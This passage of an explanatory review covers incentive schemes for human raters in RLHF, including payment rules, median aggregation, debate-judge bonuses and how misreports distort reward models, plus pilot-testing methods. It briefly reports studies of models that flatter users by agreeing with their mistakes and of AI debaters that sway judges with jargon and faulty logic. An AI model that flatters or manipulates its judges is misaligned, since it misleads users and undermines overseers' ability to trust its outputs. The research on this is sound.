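| Careful | $9 | $2 | $11 | $6 |
| Balanced | $7 | $6 | $13 | $2 |
| Funny | $1 | $8 | $9 | $0 |

If both groups are honest, the provider trains the balanced model, which is worth $7 to the safety group. The safety group pays $2, because the humor group gets $6 instead of the $8 it would have had alone. That leaves the safety group $5 ahead. If the safety group claimed that the balanced model was worth only $4 to it, the provider would train the careful one. The safety group would then get $9 of value but pay $6, leaving it $3 ahead. Without the payment, the same lie would have raised its benefit from $7 to $9.

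The price column works like the menu descriptions that Gonczarowski and colleagues recommend. The humor group's report sets the prices, and the safety group gets whichever model is worth most to it after subtracting the price. With three models, most people could probably see why lying is pointless. In practice there are countless possible models, so nobody can read the whole menu, and each group has to assign a value to every possible answer. Participants would have to trust that honesty is in their interest.

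The provider may not be able to guarantee that honest reporting is a group's best strategy. Calculating the exact payments takes an extra training run for every group, so Sun and colleagues suggest a shortcut that uses models saved partway through the main run. A group's own report affects those saved models, which removes the guarantee, although the researchers argue that manipulation would be difficult in practice. Shorter separate training runs would preserve the guarantee but might require the provider to pay some groups.

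Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with Llama 2, an open model, and two simulated groups. A group got more value from the model when it overstated its size or its differences with the other group. Once the payments were included, honesty left the group best off in every case. Because the researchers programmed the groups' lies, the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show what people would do.

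VCG also reverses the usual direction of payment by charging participants for influence. This might suit customers who share a model, but a hired rater would see the charge as a deduction from her wages.

### Paying in influence instead of money

Hao and Duan avoid money altogether. Raters state how likely it is that one answer is better than another, and the company averages their reports, giving more weight to raters who have been accurate. After each round, it learns from customers which answers they really preferred and updates the weights:

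new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

This scheme uses the same squared error as the quadratic scoring rule, so it is a scoring rule that rewards raters with influence. The constant α sets how fast bad raters lose weight. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula gives an α of about 0.12.

Suppose a rater's beliefs are accurate and she is 80 percent sure about every pair. If she reports 80 percent, her weight falls by about 1.9 percent per round. If she always reports 100 percent, it falls by 2.4 percent. After 100 rounds, she would have about 60 percent more weight if she had been honest than if she had exaggerated. Smaller misreports have a much smaller effect. If she had reported 70 percent every time, she would have about 11 percent less weight after 100 rounds than if she had been honest.

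A rater only has reason to be honest here if she wants influence for its own sake. Hao and Duan assume that she tries to maximize her total weight over all rounds. If she cared about one political topic, she could build up weight by being accurate about everything else, then use it when she lies about that topic. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the related objection that real people care about what the final model does, not about intermediate estimates.

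The rule also changes what counts as an honest report. It judges raters against customers' choices, so a rater earns influence by predicting what customers will like. Hao and Duan's model avoids any conflict between that prediction and the rater's own preference by assuming that she treats her preference as the probability that customers will agree. A rater who knows her taste is unusual would have to choose between reporting it and keeping her influence.

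In Hao and Duan's simulations, the weights ended up ordered by accuracy. The raters' preferences were random numbers, so no rater had to understand the rule.

### Does taking the median stop people from lying?

Kleine Buening and colleagues use no payments either. They estimate from each rater's choices how much she cares about features of an answer, then take the median weight for each feature. Suppose three raters give conciseness weights of 1, 3 and 8. The average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last rater pretends her weight is 80, the average rises to 28 but the median stays at 3.

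Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers every set of weights that fits the choices reasonably well and picks the model with the best worst-case result across them. Raters still have some incentive to lie, but the most anyone can gain shrinks as raters do more comparisons, halving when each rater does four times as many. The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature separately. If making answers more concise always made them less friendly, the guarantee might not hold.

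The researchers settle for limiting the gain from lying because eliminating it would sacrifice too much average satisfaction. They prove this by treating the choice of a model as an election. Under a classic voting theorem, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either can turn out badly for the other raters. With ten raters, a fully strategyproof method may achieve only a tenth of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case.

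Hao and Duan reach the opposite conclusion about medians. In their model, a median rule leads everyone to report the same arbitrary number, which may have nothing to do with their preferences. The results differ because the two papers assume raters want different things. Hao and Duan's raters want the system to use their report, so each tries to be in the middle. Kleine Buening and colleagues' raters want a model that suits them, and exaggerating doesn't bring the median closer to their position. A company would need to know which kind of rater it employs to tell whether its median rule encourages honesty.

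### Does it matter if raters miss the chance to lie?

People who often can't see that honesty is their best strategy may also fail to notice when it isn't. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how badly one rater can distort an existing method with an example in which she pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. Few raters seem likely to think of that. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about their own scheme, in which a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying if noise in the process changes reported values by at most ε. They expect groups to be honest when finding the best lie would be more trouble than that gain is worth.

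If nobody is manipulating the system, a simple average may produce a better model than a rule that guards against manipulation. This is a reasonable argument against giving up much quality to make a method fully strategyproof.

But some lies are easy to find. Overstating a group's size takes no knowledge of anyone else's preferences, and it worked in Sun and colleagues' simulations. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, participants taught an AI proposer to be fair without needing a theory of how the training worked. Raters who do the job for months can also learn tricks from each other, and one clever rater may be enough to do damage. Raters who work out how to manipulate a method gain influence at the expense of those who answer sincerely.

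People can lie a lot even when a payment scheme limits what they can gain by it. Bidders in second-price auctions, for example, overbid even though overbidding can only lose them money. When raters can gain little by lying, a mistaken lie may also lose them little, so their earnings do little to correct the mistake.

Even if no rater understands it, the median limits the effect of a few extreme reports, whether they come from scheming or confused raters. It doesn't protect against a mistake that most raters share. A strategyproof rule also lets the company truthfully tell its raters that they have nothing to gain by exaggerating.

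### What researchers told debate judges

Studies of debate are some of the few studies meant to help train AI that score or pay people based on their confidence. In these studies, two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge who can't easily check the facts decides who is right. Researchers hope that AI systems trained to win such debates will learn to tell the truth.

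In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid judges a bonus that depended on their confidence. People wrote the debaters' arguments.

Sixteen judges used a seven-point slider, with the middle meaning "abstain". The researchers set the bonuses so that a judge would do best by abstaining unless she was at least 60 percent sure, and by choosing the strongest setting only if she was at least 70 percent sure. For example, if a wrong answer loses one and a half times as much as a right answer earns, a judge does best to answer only when she is at least 60 percent sure.

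The judges reported more confidence than the researchers had expected. After surveying them, Parrish and colleagues raised the two cutoffs to 75 and 85 percent, told the judges about the change, and reminded them that abstaining was far better than answering incorrectly. Among judges who had read the opening arguments, abstentions rose from 7 to 26 percent, while wrong answers fell from 20 to 13 percent and correct answers from 73 to 61 percent.

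These figures suggest that the judges responded sensibly. Averaged over the study's four comparisons, about 64 percent of the answers they stopped giving would have been right, assuming the questions were equally hard before and after the change. An answer with a 64 percent chance of being right is worth giving under a 60 percent cutoff but not under a 75 percent one. But the share ranged from 50 to 77 percent across the comparisons, and the study introduced the new bonuses and the reminder together, so the reminder alone might have had the same effect.

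*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a proper scoring rule but paid judges by the hour, whatever they scored. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she had given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time she extended the debate. The researchers asked judges to make their average score as high as possible and ranked them by it on a leaderboard. As a judge set her probabilities, a bar graph showed the score she would get if either answer turned out to be correct.

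The logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence severely. A judge who is 80 percent sure expects a score of −0.72 if she reports 80 percent and −1.34 if she reports 99 percent. Even so, the judges' probabilities were fairly accurate overall but overconfident when they were most certain. The Pittsburgh students, who also saw how each report would pay, tended to err toward 50 percent. The two groups are hard to compare, because the judges had no money at stake and had to work out their own beliefs. The judges were also unusually well prepared. Of the 19 people who took part as debaters and judges, 12 were on a university debate team and six were on the research team.

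The judges also stopped debates too soon. A judge who was 90 percent confident needed to expect a gain of only two points in confidence for another round to be worth its 0.05 penalty. Yet in a third of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after a single round or right after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest that another round required time and effort from judges, which the scoring rule left out.

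*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler payment. Each of 369 people on Prolific read one AI-written debate about a detective story and named the culprit, for $4.50 plus 50 cents if they were right. They also rated their confidence, but the bonus depended only on the verdict, so there was almost nothing to misunderstand. When one side used tricks such as needless jargon or faulty logic, verdicts still shifted toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The bonus gave judges a reason to report their beliefs truthfully, but the tricks had already changed those beliefs.

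## How do misreports change the model trained on them?

Some misreports barely affect the trained model, while others reverse which answer it learns to prefer. Telling them apart requires tracing how a report becomes a reward and how that reward changes the model's behavior.

### From reports to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model predicts raters' choices from the difference between two rewards. To train a reward model, developers use it in reverse. If a share p of raters prefers answer B to answer A, the difference that fits is

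reward of B − reward of A = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds in favor of B. If 80 percent of raters prefer B, the odds are 4 to 1 and the difference is ln 4, or 1.39. The difference is zero if raters split evenly and negative if fewer than half prefer B. A company that asks raters for probabilities instead of choices can use the average stated probability as p.

In the last stage of training, the reward difference changes what the language model writes. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which τ is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. It implies that

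new odds of B over A = old odds × e^(reward difference / τ)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either answer. With τ at 1, a reward difference of 1.39 makes it write B four times as often as A, which matches the raters' 80 percent. Lowering τ to 0.5 weakens the penalty, and the model writes B 16 times as often as A. A weaker penalty exaggerates any difference the reward model has learned, including any part that comes from misreports.

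### Which errors disappear with more data?

If some raters report a few points too high and others a few points too low, the errors tend to cancel out as the company collects more reports. Errors from careless clicking don't cancel out, because random clicks always pull the recorded share toward 50 percent. A bias that many raters share doesn't cancel out either.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters who would normally split evenly between two answers, except that something makes a fifth of them 15 percentage points more likely to choose B. The recorded share choosing B rises to 53 percent. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 points, so nobody would notice a 3-point shift. With 10,000, the standard error falls to half a point, but the recorded share is still centered on 53 percent, so the extra data only make the company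 more confident in the wrong number.

A share of 53 percent gives a reward difference of 0.12 where there should be none. The trained model would then write B 53 percent of the time with τ at 1, and about 77 percent of the time with τ at 0.1.

Raters who work under the same conditions may also make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error of a 50 percent share would then be about 7 points instead of 1.6. This correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

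Raters who misread a payment rule could cause both problems. They might all have learned the rule from the same instructions or forum post, and so make mistakes in the same direction.

### Three illustrations

The numbers in these examples are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

Suppose every rater believes that B is 80 percent likely to be the better answer but reports 70 percent. The binarized scoring rule produced this kind of center bias in Pittsburgh. The reward difference falls from 1.39 to 0.85, and with τ at 1, the model would write B 70 percent of the time instead of 80.

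Center bias, a pull toward 50 percent, usually shrinks large reward differences by a greater proportion than small ones. If it shrank them all by the same proportion, the company could undo it by lowering τ by that proportion. The table assumes that each report is two thirds the rater's belief and one third a default of 50 percent. This is Zihlmann's formula, with the weight chosen so that a rater who believes 80 percent reports 70.

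| Belief that B is better | Report | Honest reward difference | Learned reward difference | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.27 | 66% |
| 80% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.85 | 61% |
| 95% | 80% | 2.94 | 1.39 | 47% |
| 99% | 83% | 4.60 | 1.56 | 34% |

Misreports shrink an answer's advantage most when raters are almost certain it is better. That answer ends up with only a slightly larger advantage than one they are fairly sure is better.

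Center bias can matter even though it reverses no single comparison. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies models that agree with a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. It shows that a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters think an agreeable answer has a 60 percent chance of being better than each of six bland corrections, but are 95 percent sure that a seventh, clear correction is better than the agreeable answer. If they report these beliefs accurately, the corrections have the higher average reward. With the center bias in the table, the agreeable answer does. If training then changed the model only slightly, the model would agree with the mistake more often. Stronger training would still lead it to give the clear correction.

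Now suppose the raters fall into two equal groups. One believes B is 80 percent likely to be better, and the other puts the chance at 30 percent. Their average is 55 percent, so training should slightly favor B. If the first group reports 60 percent and the second reports honestly, the average falls to 45 percent. The reward difference changes from 0.20 to −0.20, and training favors A instead.

The direction changed because only one group misreported. If both groups had shifted their reports equally toward 50 percent, the average would have moved closer to 50 percent without crossing it. Real misreporting can be just as uneven. For example, distraction worsened BDM offers mainly among students with low reasoning scores.

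In the last example, 70 percent of raters prefer B and 30 percent prefer A, but the company pays them for agreeing with each other. Everyone expects B to be the popular answer, so everyone reports B. With honest reports, the reward difference was 0.85. With unanimous reports, the formula gives ln(1/0), which is infinite, so the fit keeps improving as the difference grows. In practice, other comparisons and limited training would keep the difference finite. If the reward model settled on a 99 percent chance that a rater reports B, the difference would be 4.6. With τ at 1, the trained model would then write A 1 percent of the time instead of 30 percent.

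The company would also lose any sign that people disagreed. If raters had instead coordinated on the longer answer, they could all have chosen the one that most of them liked less.

### When can a company correct reports afterwards?

If a rater distorts her beliefs in a regular way, a company may be able to measure the distortion and reverse it. *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, which despite its title concerns proper scoring rules and not the Bayesian truth serum, develops this approach for people whose attitudes to risk distort their reports. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, worked on an earlier version. For a rater, the procedure would be:

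1. Ask her to report a range of probabilities that the company already knows, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from a described urn.
2. Plot her reports against the true probabilities to estimate how she distorts them.
3. When she later reports on an AI answer, find the belief that would have produced that report.

If she reports 70 percent whenever the true chance is 80, a later report of 70 percent becomes 80. The company can also summarize her distortion in a formula. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one with a single parameter, γ:

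corrected probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

This multiplies the logarithm of the odds by γ and leaves reports of 0, 50 and 100 percent unchanged. A γ of 1.64 turns a report of 70 percent into 80 percent.

However, the company would need to test several known probabilities to choose the right formula. Applying the same γ and reversing the mixture in the table give the same correction for the report of 70 percent, but they turn a report of 80 percent into 91 and 95 percent, respectively.

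It would also have to correct each rater before averaging. In the two-group example, raising the first group's reports from 60 back to 80 percent restores the correct average of 55. Applying the formula to the average of 45 percent instead pushes it further below 50. An average near 50 percent doesn't show that anyone misreported. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* notes that averages of probability forecasts are too cautious even when each forecaster's own probabilities are accurate.

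Misreports can be corrected only if different beliefs produce different reports. According to a later paper on scoring rules, the 93 participants in the 2009 truth serum experiment gave an answer of exactly 50 percent in 15.3 percent of cases, when they should have done so in 5 percent. If a rater says 50 percent whenever she believes anything from 40 to 60, no formula can recover her belief from her report. Paying raters for agreement makes this problem worse, because splits of 60 to 40, 70 to 30 and 95 to 5 may all become unanimous votes.

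The correction also works only if the rater distorts her judgments of AI answers in the same way as she distorts known odds. This is doubtful, because people seem to rely on a default mainly when they have to estimate the probability themselves. A company that tested raters only on urns with known odds could wrongly conclude that they needed no correction.

A correction for a rater's misreports also works only if she keeps misreporting in the same way. Students in Pittsburgh who received feedback changed how they misreported within ten rounds, so a correction based on a rater's first day could be wrong a month later.

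Finally, the company needs enough test questions for each rater. If her reports at a given probability have a standard deviation of 10 points, 25 questions would measure her average report to within about 2 points. However, correcting her reports magnifies errors near the extremes. Reversing the mixture turns a report of 80 percent into 95 percent and a report of 82 percent into 98 percent, so a 2-point error changes the reward difference from 2.94 to 3.89.

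A similar correction could work for amounts of money. A seller who mistakes the BDM mechanism for a first-price auction should ask for the midpoint between her value and the maximum price. If the maximum is $10 and she asks for $7.50, the company can double her asking price and subtract $10 to recover her value of $5. But if another seller picked $3 at random, the same calculation would give her a value of minus $4. The company would first have to test a seller with objects of known value to show that she makes this mistake consistently.

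### Can the ratings reveal who is distorting them?

Calibration questions cost time, so a company might prefer to infer each rater's distortion from her ordinary ratings. Liu and colleagues describe a common method that adds a rationality parameter β for each rater:

P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × reward difference))

Raters with a high β nearly always choose the answer with the higher reward, but their choices become almost random as β approaches zero. A β of 0.61 would reproduce the shift from 80 to 70 percent. But no positive β can describe a rater who tends to favor the worse answer, because a positive β changes only the strength of a preference.

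Ordinary comparisons may not reveal much about hidden groups of raters, either. A 45 percent average could come from one group that is nearly undecided, or from two groups at 60 and 30 percent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that comparisons of two answers can't identify hidden types of rater, and that the company needs rankings of at least three. Even then, the company would learn that raters differ, but not whether they have different tastes or understand the payment differently.

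### What recent studies of distorted feedback found

Several studies from 2026 examine systematic distortion in preference data. None of them isolates the effect of misunderstanding a payment rule.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a language model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeable responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers generated several new responses and kept the one with the highest reward, choosing from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

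This shows how selecting for reward can strengthen an existing tilt, but not where the tilt came from. It might arise because raters like supportive answers or share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeable answers. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and misreports caused by a payment rule may have no comparable feature in the text.

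Ghafouri and colleagues studied the raters in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent raters were more permissive as a group. Averaging more of them would not remove that difference.

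The paper's appendix shows a smaller effect than its headline figure, that filtering flipped 18.6 percent of majority verdicts. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when all the raters came from the consistent half, and 11 flipped when all came from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11 percent. The headline figure appears to be based on the sum of the two counts.

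Consistent raters aren't necessarily more accurate, so the stricter verdicts may not be better. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their evidence concerns unstable opinions and sensitivity to wording. In another dataset, for example, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers didn't compare payment rules, so they can't say whether pay contributed to any of this.

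Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could be another source of shared bias, because raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but report no measured effect on preference data. Most of the evidence they cite about strain comes from content moderation, where workers review disturbing material.

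The audit would check whether preferences drift during a session, shift at the same time across raters, or change most on distressing topics. If preferences were stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Drift alone wouldn't identify the cause, because raters could also change their answers as they gradually learned to exploit a bonus.

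In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the influence of biased choices during training by letting β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model estimates how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as relying too heavily on the first number mentioned. Training then gives less weight to choices that are more likely to be biased.

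They tested this on questions with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. In the main test, simulated raters preferred the wrong answer three times as often as the right one. The model trained with varying β answered 67.6 percent of the test questions correctly, up from 42.4 percent before this training. With β fixed at 1, it answered only 1.8 percent correctly. A quarter of the training labels had favored the correct answer, so training with fixed β exaggerated the raters' bias. Lowering β equally for every comparison didn't help.

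The method's benefit depends on how well the judge recognizes the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognized more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed-β model. For the four it recognized less than 55 percent of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher. A judge can sometimes spot faulty reasoning in the answer a rater chose. But if a rater reports 70 percent instead of 80 because she misread the payment rule, she still favors the same answer, and the judge could not detect her mistake from the answer's text.

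### Would plain choices avoid the problem?

A company could avoid much of this by asking raters which answer is better and paying them a flat rate. They would have no formula to misread and no reason to hedge. Choices are also less sensitive to center bias than probabilities. A rater who believes B is 80 percent likely to be better will click B, even if bias lowers that figure to 70 or 51 percent.

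Plain choices don't remove carelessness, sensitivity to wording or a shared preference for agreeable answers. They also don't record how strongly each rater favors an answer. In the example with two equal groups, everyone in the first would choose B and everyone in the second would choose A, so the vote would be tied even though honest probabilities averaged 55 percent for B. A tie is still better than the result of the biased probability reports, which made A the winner.

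The Bradley-Terry model is used to infer how strongly raters prefer an answer from how often they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, and one click can't show whether raters would choose one answer 55 or 95 percent of the time. A reward model can recover some of this information from similar pairs. But even unlimited clicks would show only how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much the difference matters to them.

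To measure how much harm this does, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to say which model they preferred overall. Raters also chose the better answer to each prompt and stated how much they would pay for the improvement. A training method that used these amounts favored the raters' preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for a method that used only their choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method that used the amounts favored the preferred model 92 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the method that used only choices.

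The researchers report that stating an amount made each task 6 to 10 percent longer. Since the raters never had to pay, a company may be able to collect useful information about how strong preferences are without a truth-eliciting payment. The stated amounts may still be exaggerated or inconsistent, however.

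## How can a payment rule be tested on raters before it is used?

A company that still wants to use a truth-eliciting payment can test fairly cheaply whether its own raters will misreport under it. The test requires questions with known honest answers and a hundred or more raters, split into groups that are each paid differently.

### Direct and indirect tests

In their 2024 review, Danz and colleagues distinguish indirect tests, which examine how people behave when using a mechanism, from direct tests, which offer people the mechanism's incentives alone.

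The comparison of informed and uninformed students in Pittsburgh was an indirect test. Everyone answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain why the informed group made more mistakes. But an indirect test records only reports, so it can't distinguish misunderstanding from hedging.

A direct test shows whether people pick the theoretically best option when nothing else interferes. In one respect it is harder than the real task. In Danz and colleagues' direct test, people chose between pairs of lottery tickets without guidance, while everyone who reported a probability had read that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning. The choices were more scattered than the reports. A rater who would follow the advice about accuracy on the job could easily fail a direct test.

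Direct tests also don't suit every rule. The BSR turns each report into a pair of lottery tickets, which an experimenter can offer without mentioning beliefs. Sun points out that the BDM mechanism can't be tested this way because it uses a random draw.

The indirect test matters more to a company because it measures the kind of report the company will receive. If raters do badly on it, a direct test can help explain why. The instructions are probably the problem if raters choose the best tickets when they see them side by side but still misreport. If raters also choose badly in the side-by-side comparison, clearer instructions are less likely to be enough.

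### A pilot, step by step

Suppose a company wants to use the BSR to pay raters for saying how likely it is that a citation is real. It could run this pilot:

1. Write tasks with known odds, such as "This folder holds ten citations, and eight are real. The computer picks one. How likely is it to be real?"
2. Assign raters at random to flat pay, to the BSR with full details, or to the BSR with only the statement that honest reports give the best chance of the prize.
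3. Give all three groups the same tasks, the same way of entering answers and about the same average pay.
4. Let them work for several rounds, and show them as much about their earnings as they would see on the job.
5. Compare how often reports are wrong, in which direction they err, how long raters take and how many quit.

The choice of odds affects whether the company can tell which way raters' errors lean. Odds of 20, 30, 70 and 80 percent are on average as far from 50 percent as from the nearer extreme, so careless errors should fall about equally on both sides. A surplus toward the middle then suggests center bias. The company should also decide beforehand how close a report must be to the true number to count as truthful. When Danz and colleagues accepted anything within five points, the share of reports of uneven odds counted as false fell from 52.8 to 40.6 percent in the fully informed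 group.

The third step guards against a mistake that Healy describes in his teaching slides. In one experiment, some people chose between $4 and a 50% chance of $10. Others faced the same choice plus another, between $3 and a 50% chance of $12. If the two groups answer the shared question differently, the payment method may be the cause, but the extra question may also have changed how people judged the $4. Healy's remedy is to show both groups both questions and pay one group only for the shared one. Similarly, if raters on flat pay typed a number while the others moved a slider, the company couldn't tell whether the payment or the slider had caused a difference in their answers.

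It is useful to record the time raters spend on the instructions separately from the time they spend on the tasks. In Sun's BDM experiment, people given the full details spent about two and a half minutes on the incentives page, compared with 25 seconds for those given only the bare statement, but they spent no longer on the tasks. One participant complained of "totally convoluted directions and way to much to digest".

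Raters who feel like that may quit, which can make a bad rule look good. Suppose each group has 100 raters, 30 of whom would misreport. If 20 of those 30 quit after reading the full details, only 10 of the remaining 80 misreport. The error rate appears to fall from 30 to 12.5 percent, although nobody has become more honest. The company should report dropout alongside the error rate and check whether its conclusion still holds if everyone who quit is counted as a misreporter.

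Comparing the two BSR groups shows how knowing the rule's details affects what raters report. If the fully informed raters misreport more, the rule has failed the indirect test. Comparing the BSR groups with the flat-pay group shows whether the company needs the rule, since online workers in earlier studies did about as well when researchers simply asked them. If all three groups do badly, the problem is more likely to be the task or the screen than the payment.

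### How many raters does the pilot need?

The Pittsburgh experiment gives a realistic difference to look for, with false reports at 41.5 percent among the fully informed and 21.7 percent among the uninformed. Call these rates p₁ and p₂, and their average p̄. To detect such a difference at the 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of finding it if it exists, each group needs

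n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two terms in the bracket are 1.29 and 0.54. The square of their sum is about 3.35, and dividing that by 0.198² gives a little over 85, so each group needs 86 reports.

Those reports have to be independent, and ten reports from one rater aren't. A rater who has misunderstood the rule on one task will probably misunderstand it on the next, so her later reports mostly repeat what the company has already learned about her. In the study by Danz and colleagues, each group had about 60 students and 600 reports. If those reports had been independent, the standard error of the 41.5 percent figure would have been 2.0 points. After allowing for repeated reports from the same student, Danz and colleagues put it at 4.2 points. About 140 independent reports would give the same standard error, so each student's ten reports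 provided roughly as much information as two independent ones.

When one person gives m reports, they count as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent reports, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The Pittsburgh figures imply a ρ of about 0.43, which gives the following requirements.

| Tasks per rater | Worth in independent reports | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 86 |
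| 5 | 1.8 | 47 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 42 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 40 |

Going from one task per rater to five nearly halves the number of raters needed, but going from ten to twenty reduces it by only two per group. Beyond ten tasks, the company should spend its money on more raters. Longer sessions are still useful for checking whether errors grow as raters see their pay.

Detecting smaller differences takes far larger samples. A rise from 21.7 to 31.7 percent requires about 306 independent reports per group, or 150 raters doing ten tasks each. The Pittsburgh calculator cut false reports by 9 points overall, but with about 60 people in each group, the drop wasn't statistically significant. A pilot of the same size could easily find "no significant difference" between two rules even when there is one that matters.

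Testing peer-based payments takes more raters. When raters' pay depends on each other's answers, one group may settle on answering honestly and another on a shared trick for raising their pay, so each group counts as a single observation.

### What a comprehension quiz can't settle

A quiz is much cheaper than a pilot, and it identifies some of the people who are likely to give false reports. Sun asked participants four questions about the incentives at the end of her experiment. Those who had the full details and missed at least one question gave false reports about 23 percentage points more often than people who had read only that honesty was in their interest. Those who had the full details and got all four right gave false reports only about 1 point more often than that same comparison group.

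Sun's explanation, that people were confused about the incentives, is plausible, but she didn't assign people to pass or fail the quiz. Those who failed may be careless generally, and might have misreported even without reading about the BDM. A company could check this by testing all raters' reasoning before assigning them to groups, then comparing raters with similar scores. It shouldn't remove raters who fail a quiz on the rule from only the fully informed group, because that would compare the best readers under one payment with everyone under another.

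A quiz is a better test of understanding than asking raters whether they understand. In Pittsburgh, 83 percent of the fully informed students said they understood how their reports affected their pay, compared with 70 percent of the uninformed students. Yet the fully informed students gave nearly twice as many false reports.

### Can students or online workers stand in for raters?

A company might prefer to try a new rule on outsiders first. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) compared three common sources of participants, spending about $1,650 on each. Everyone played four short games with a partner. In two of the games, one option was better for both the player and the pair as a whole, whatever the partner did. For example, a player might earn $17 instead of $16 if the partner cooperated, and $12 instead of $10 if not. Few attentive players would have a reason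 to choose the worse option.

| Participants | Number | Chose the worse option at least once | Estimated share ignoring the incentives | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 74 | 11% | 14% | $22.00 |
| Prolific | 385 | 12% | 19% | $4.40 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 548 | 37% | about 60% | $3.00 |

On Mechanical Turk, 48 percent of people chose the worse option at least once when it came first in the list, even though they had all passed a comprehension check.

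Inattention of this kind makes differences between payment rules harder to detect. Suppose 60 percent of a pool move the slider at random, almost never hitting the right number, and the rest behave like the Pittsburgh students. The false-report rates become about 76 and 68 percent, and detecting the difference takes roughly 500 independent reports per group instead of 86. At $3 a person, that can still be affordable. Gupta and colleagues calculate that if noise were the only concern, Prolific would be the best value of the three by a wide margin.

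But the online participants also responded less to changes in the incentives. In the other two games, players could gain by betraying their partner. Students cooperated noticeably more when betrayal paid less, while people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk hardly changed their behavior. A much starker change did affect people on Prolific, but still less than in comparable laboratory studies. Generosity toward the partner may explain part of this weaker response, and it wouldn't matter to a rater working alone. If the rest carries over to rating tasks, tests on students will tend to overestimate how much a payment rule changes online raters' reports, for better or worse.

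Working raters differ from all three pools. The company has selected and trained them, and they may lose the job if they do it badly. The BDM results from Uganda and from students with the $2 card showed how much populations can differ. An outside pool is good enough for finding confusing sentences in the instructions, but the company needs a random sample of its own raters to estimate an error rate.

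### From known odds to opinions about AI outputs

Testers can easily recognize honest reports when the odds are known, but reporting honestly may then be too easy to test the payment rule well. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel gave Ohio State participants a jar in which 12 of 20 marbles were red. Of those given full details of the BSR, 97 percent correctly reported 60 percent. Of those who knew only that honesty was best, 92 percent did, so hiding the details brought no benefit.

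Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh interface caused some of the misreporting there. The students clicked on a slider instead of typing a number, and the true odds may have been too small on the screen. The slider can't fully explain the misreporting, because the uninformed students used it too. The jar was also a weak test of center bias, since 60 percent is already close to the middle. Still, the disagreement is a good reason for a company to run its pilot on the screens its raters will use. The company could also add a group that reads the payment details in the instructions but doesn't see them while answering, which is the layout Healy and Kagel recommend.

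They also tested a rule that rewards exaggeration. It paid in proportion to the stated probability, so the best report for the jar was 100 percent, but nearly 90 percent of people working alone still reported 60 percent. A pilot that used such an easy task with known odds would therefore have made a bad rule look good. A company could include this kind of rule in its pilot as a check. If raters are just as honest under it as under the rule being tested, the company can't use those tasks to tell good incentives from bad ones.

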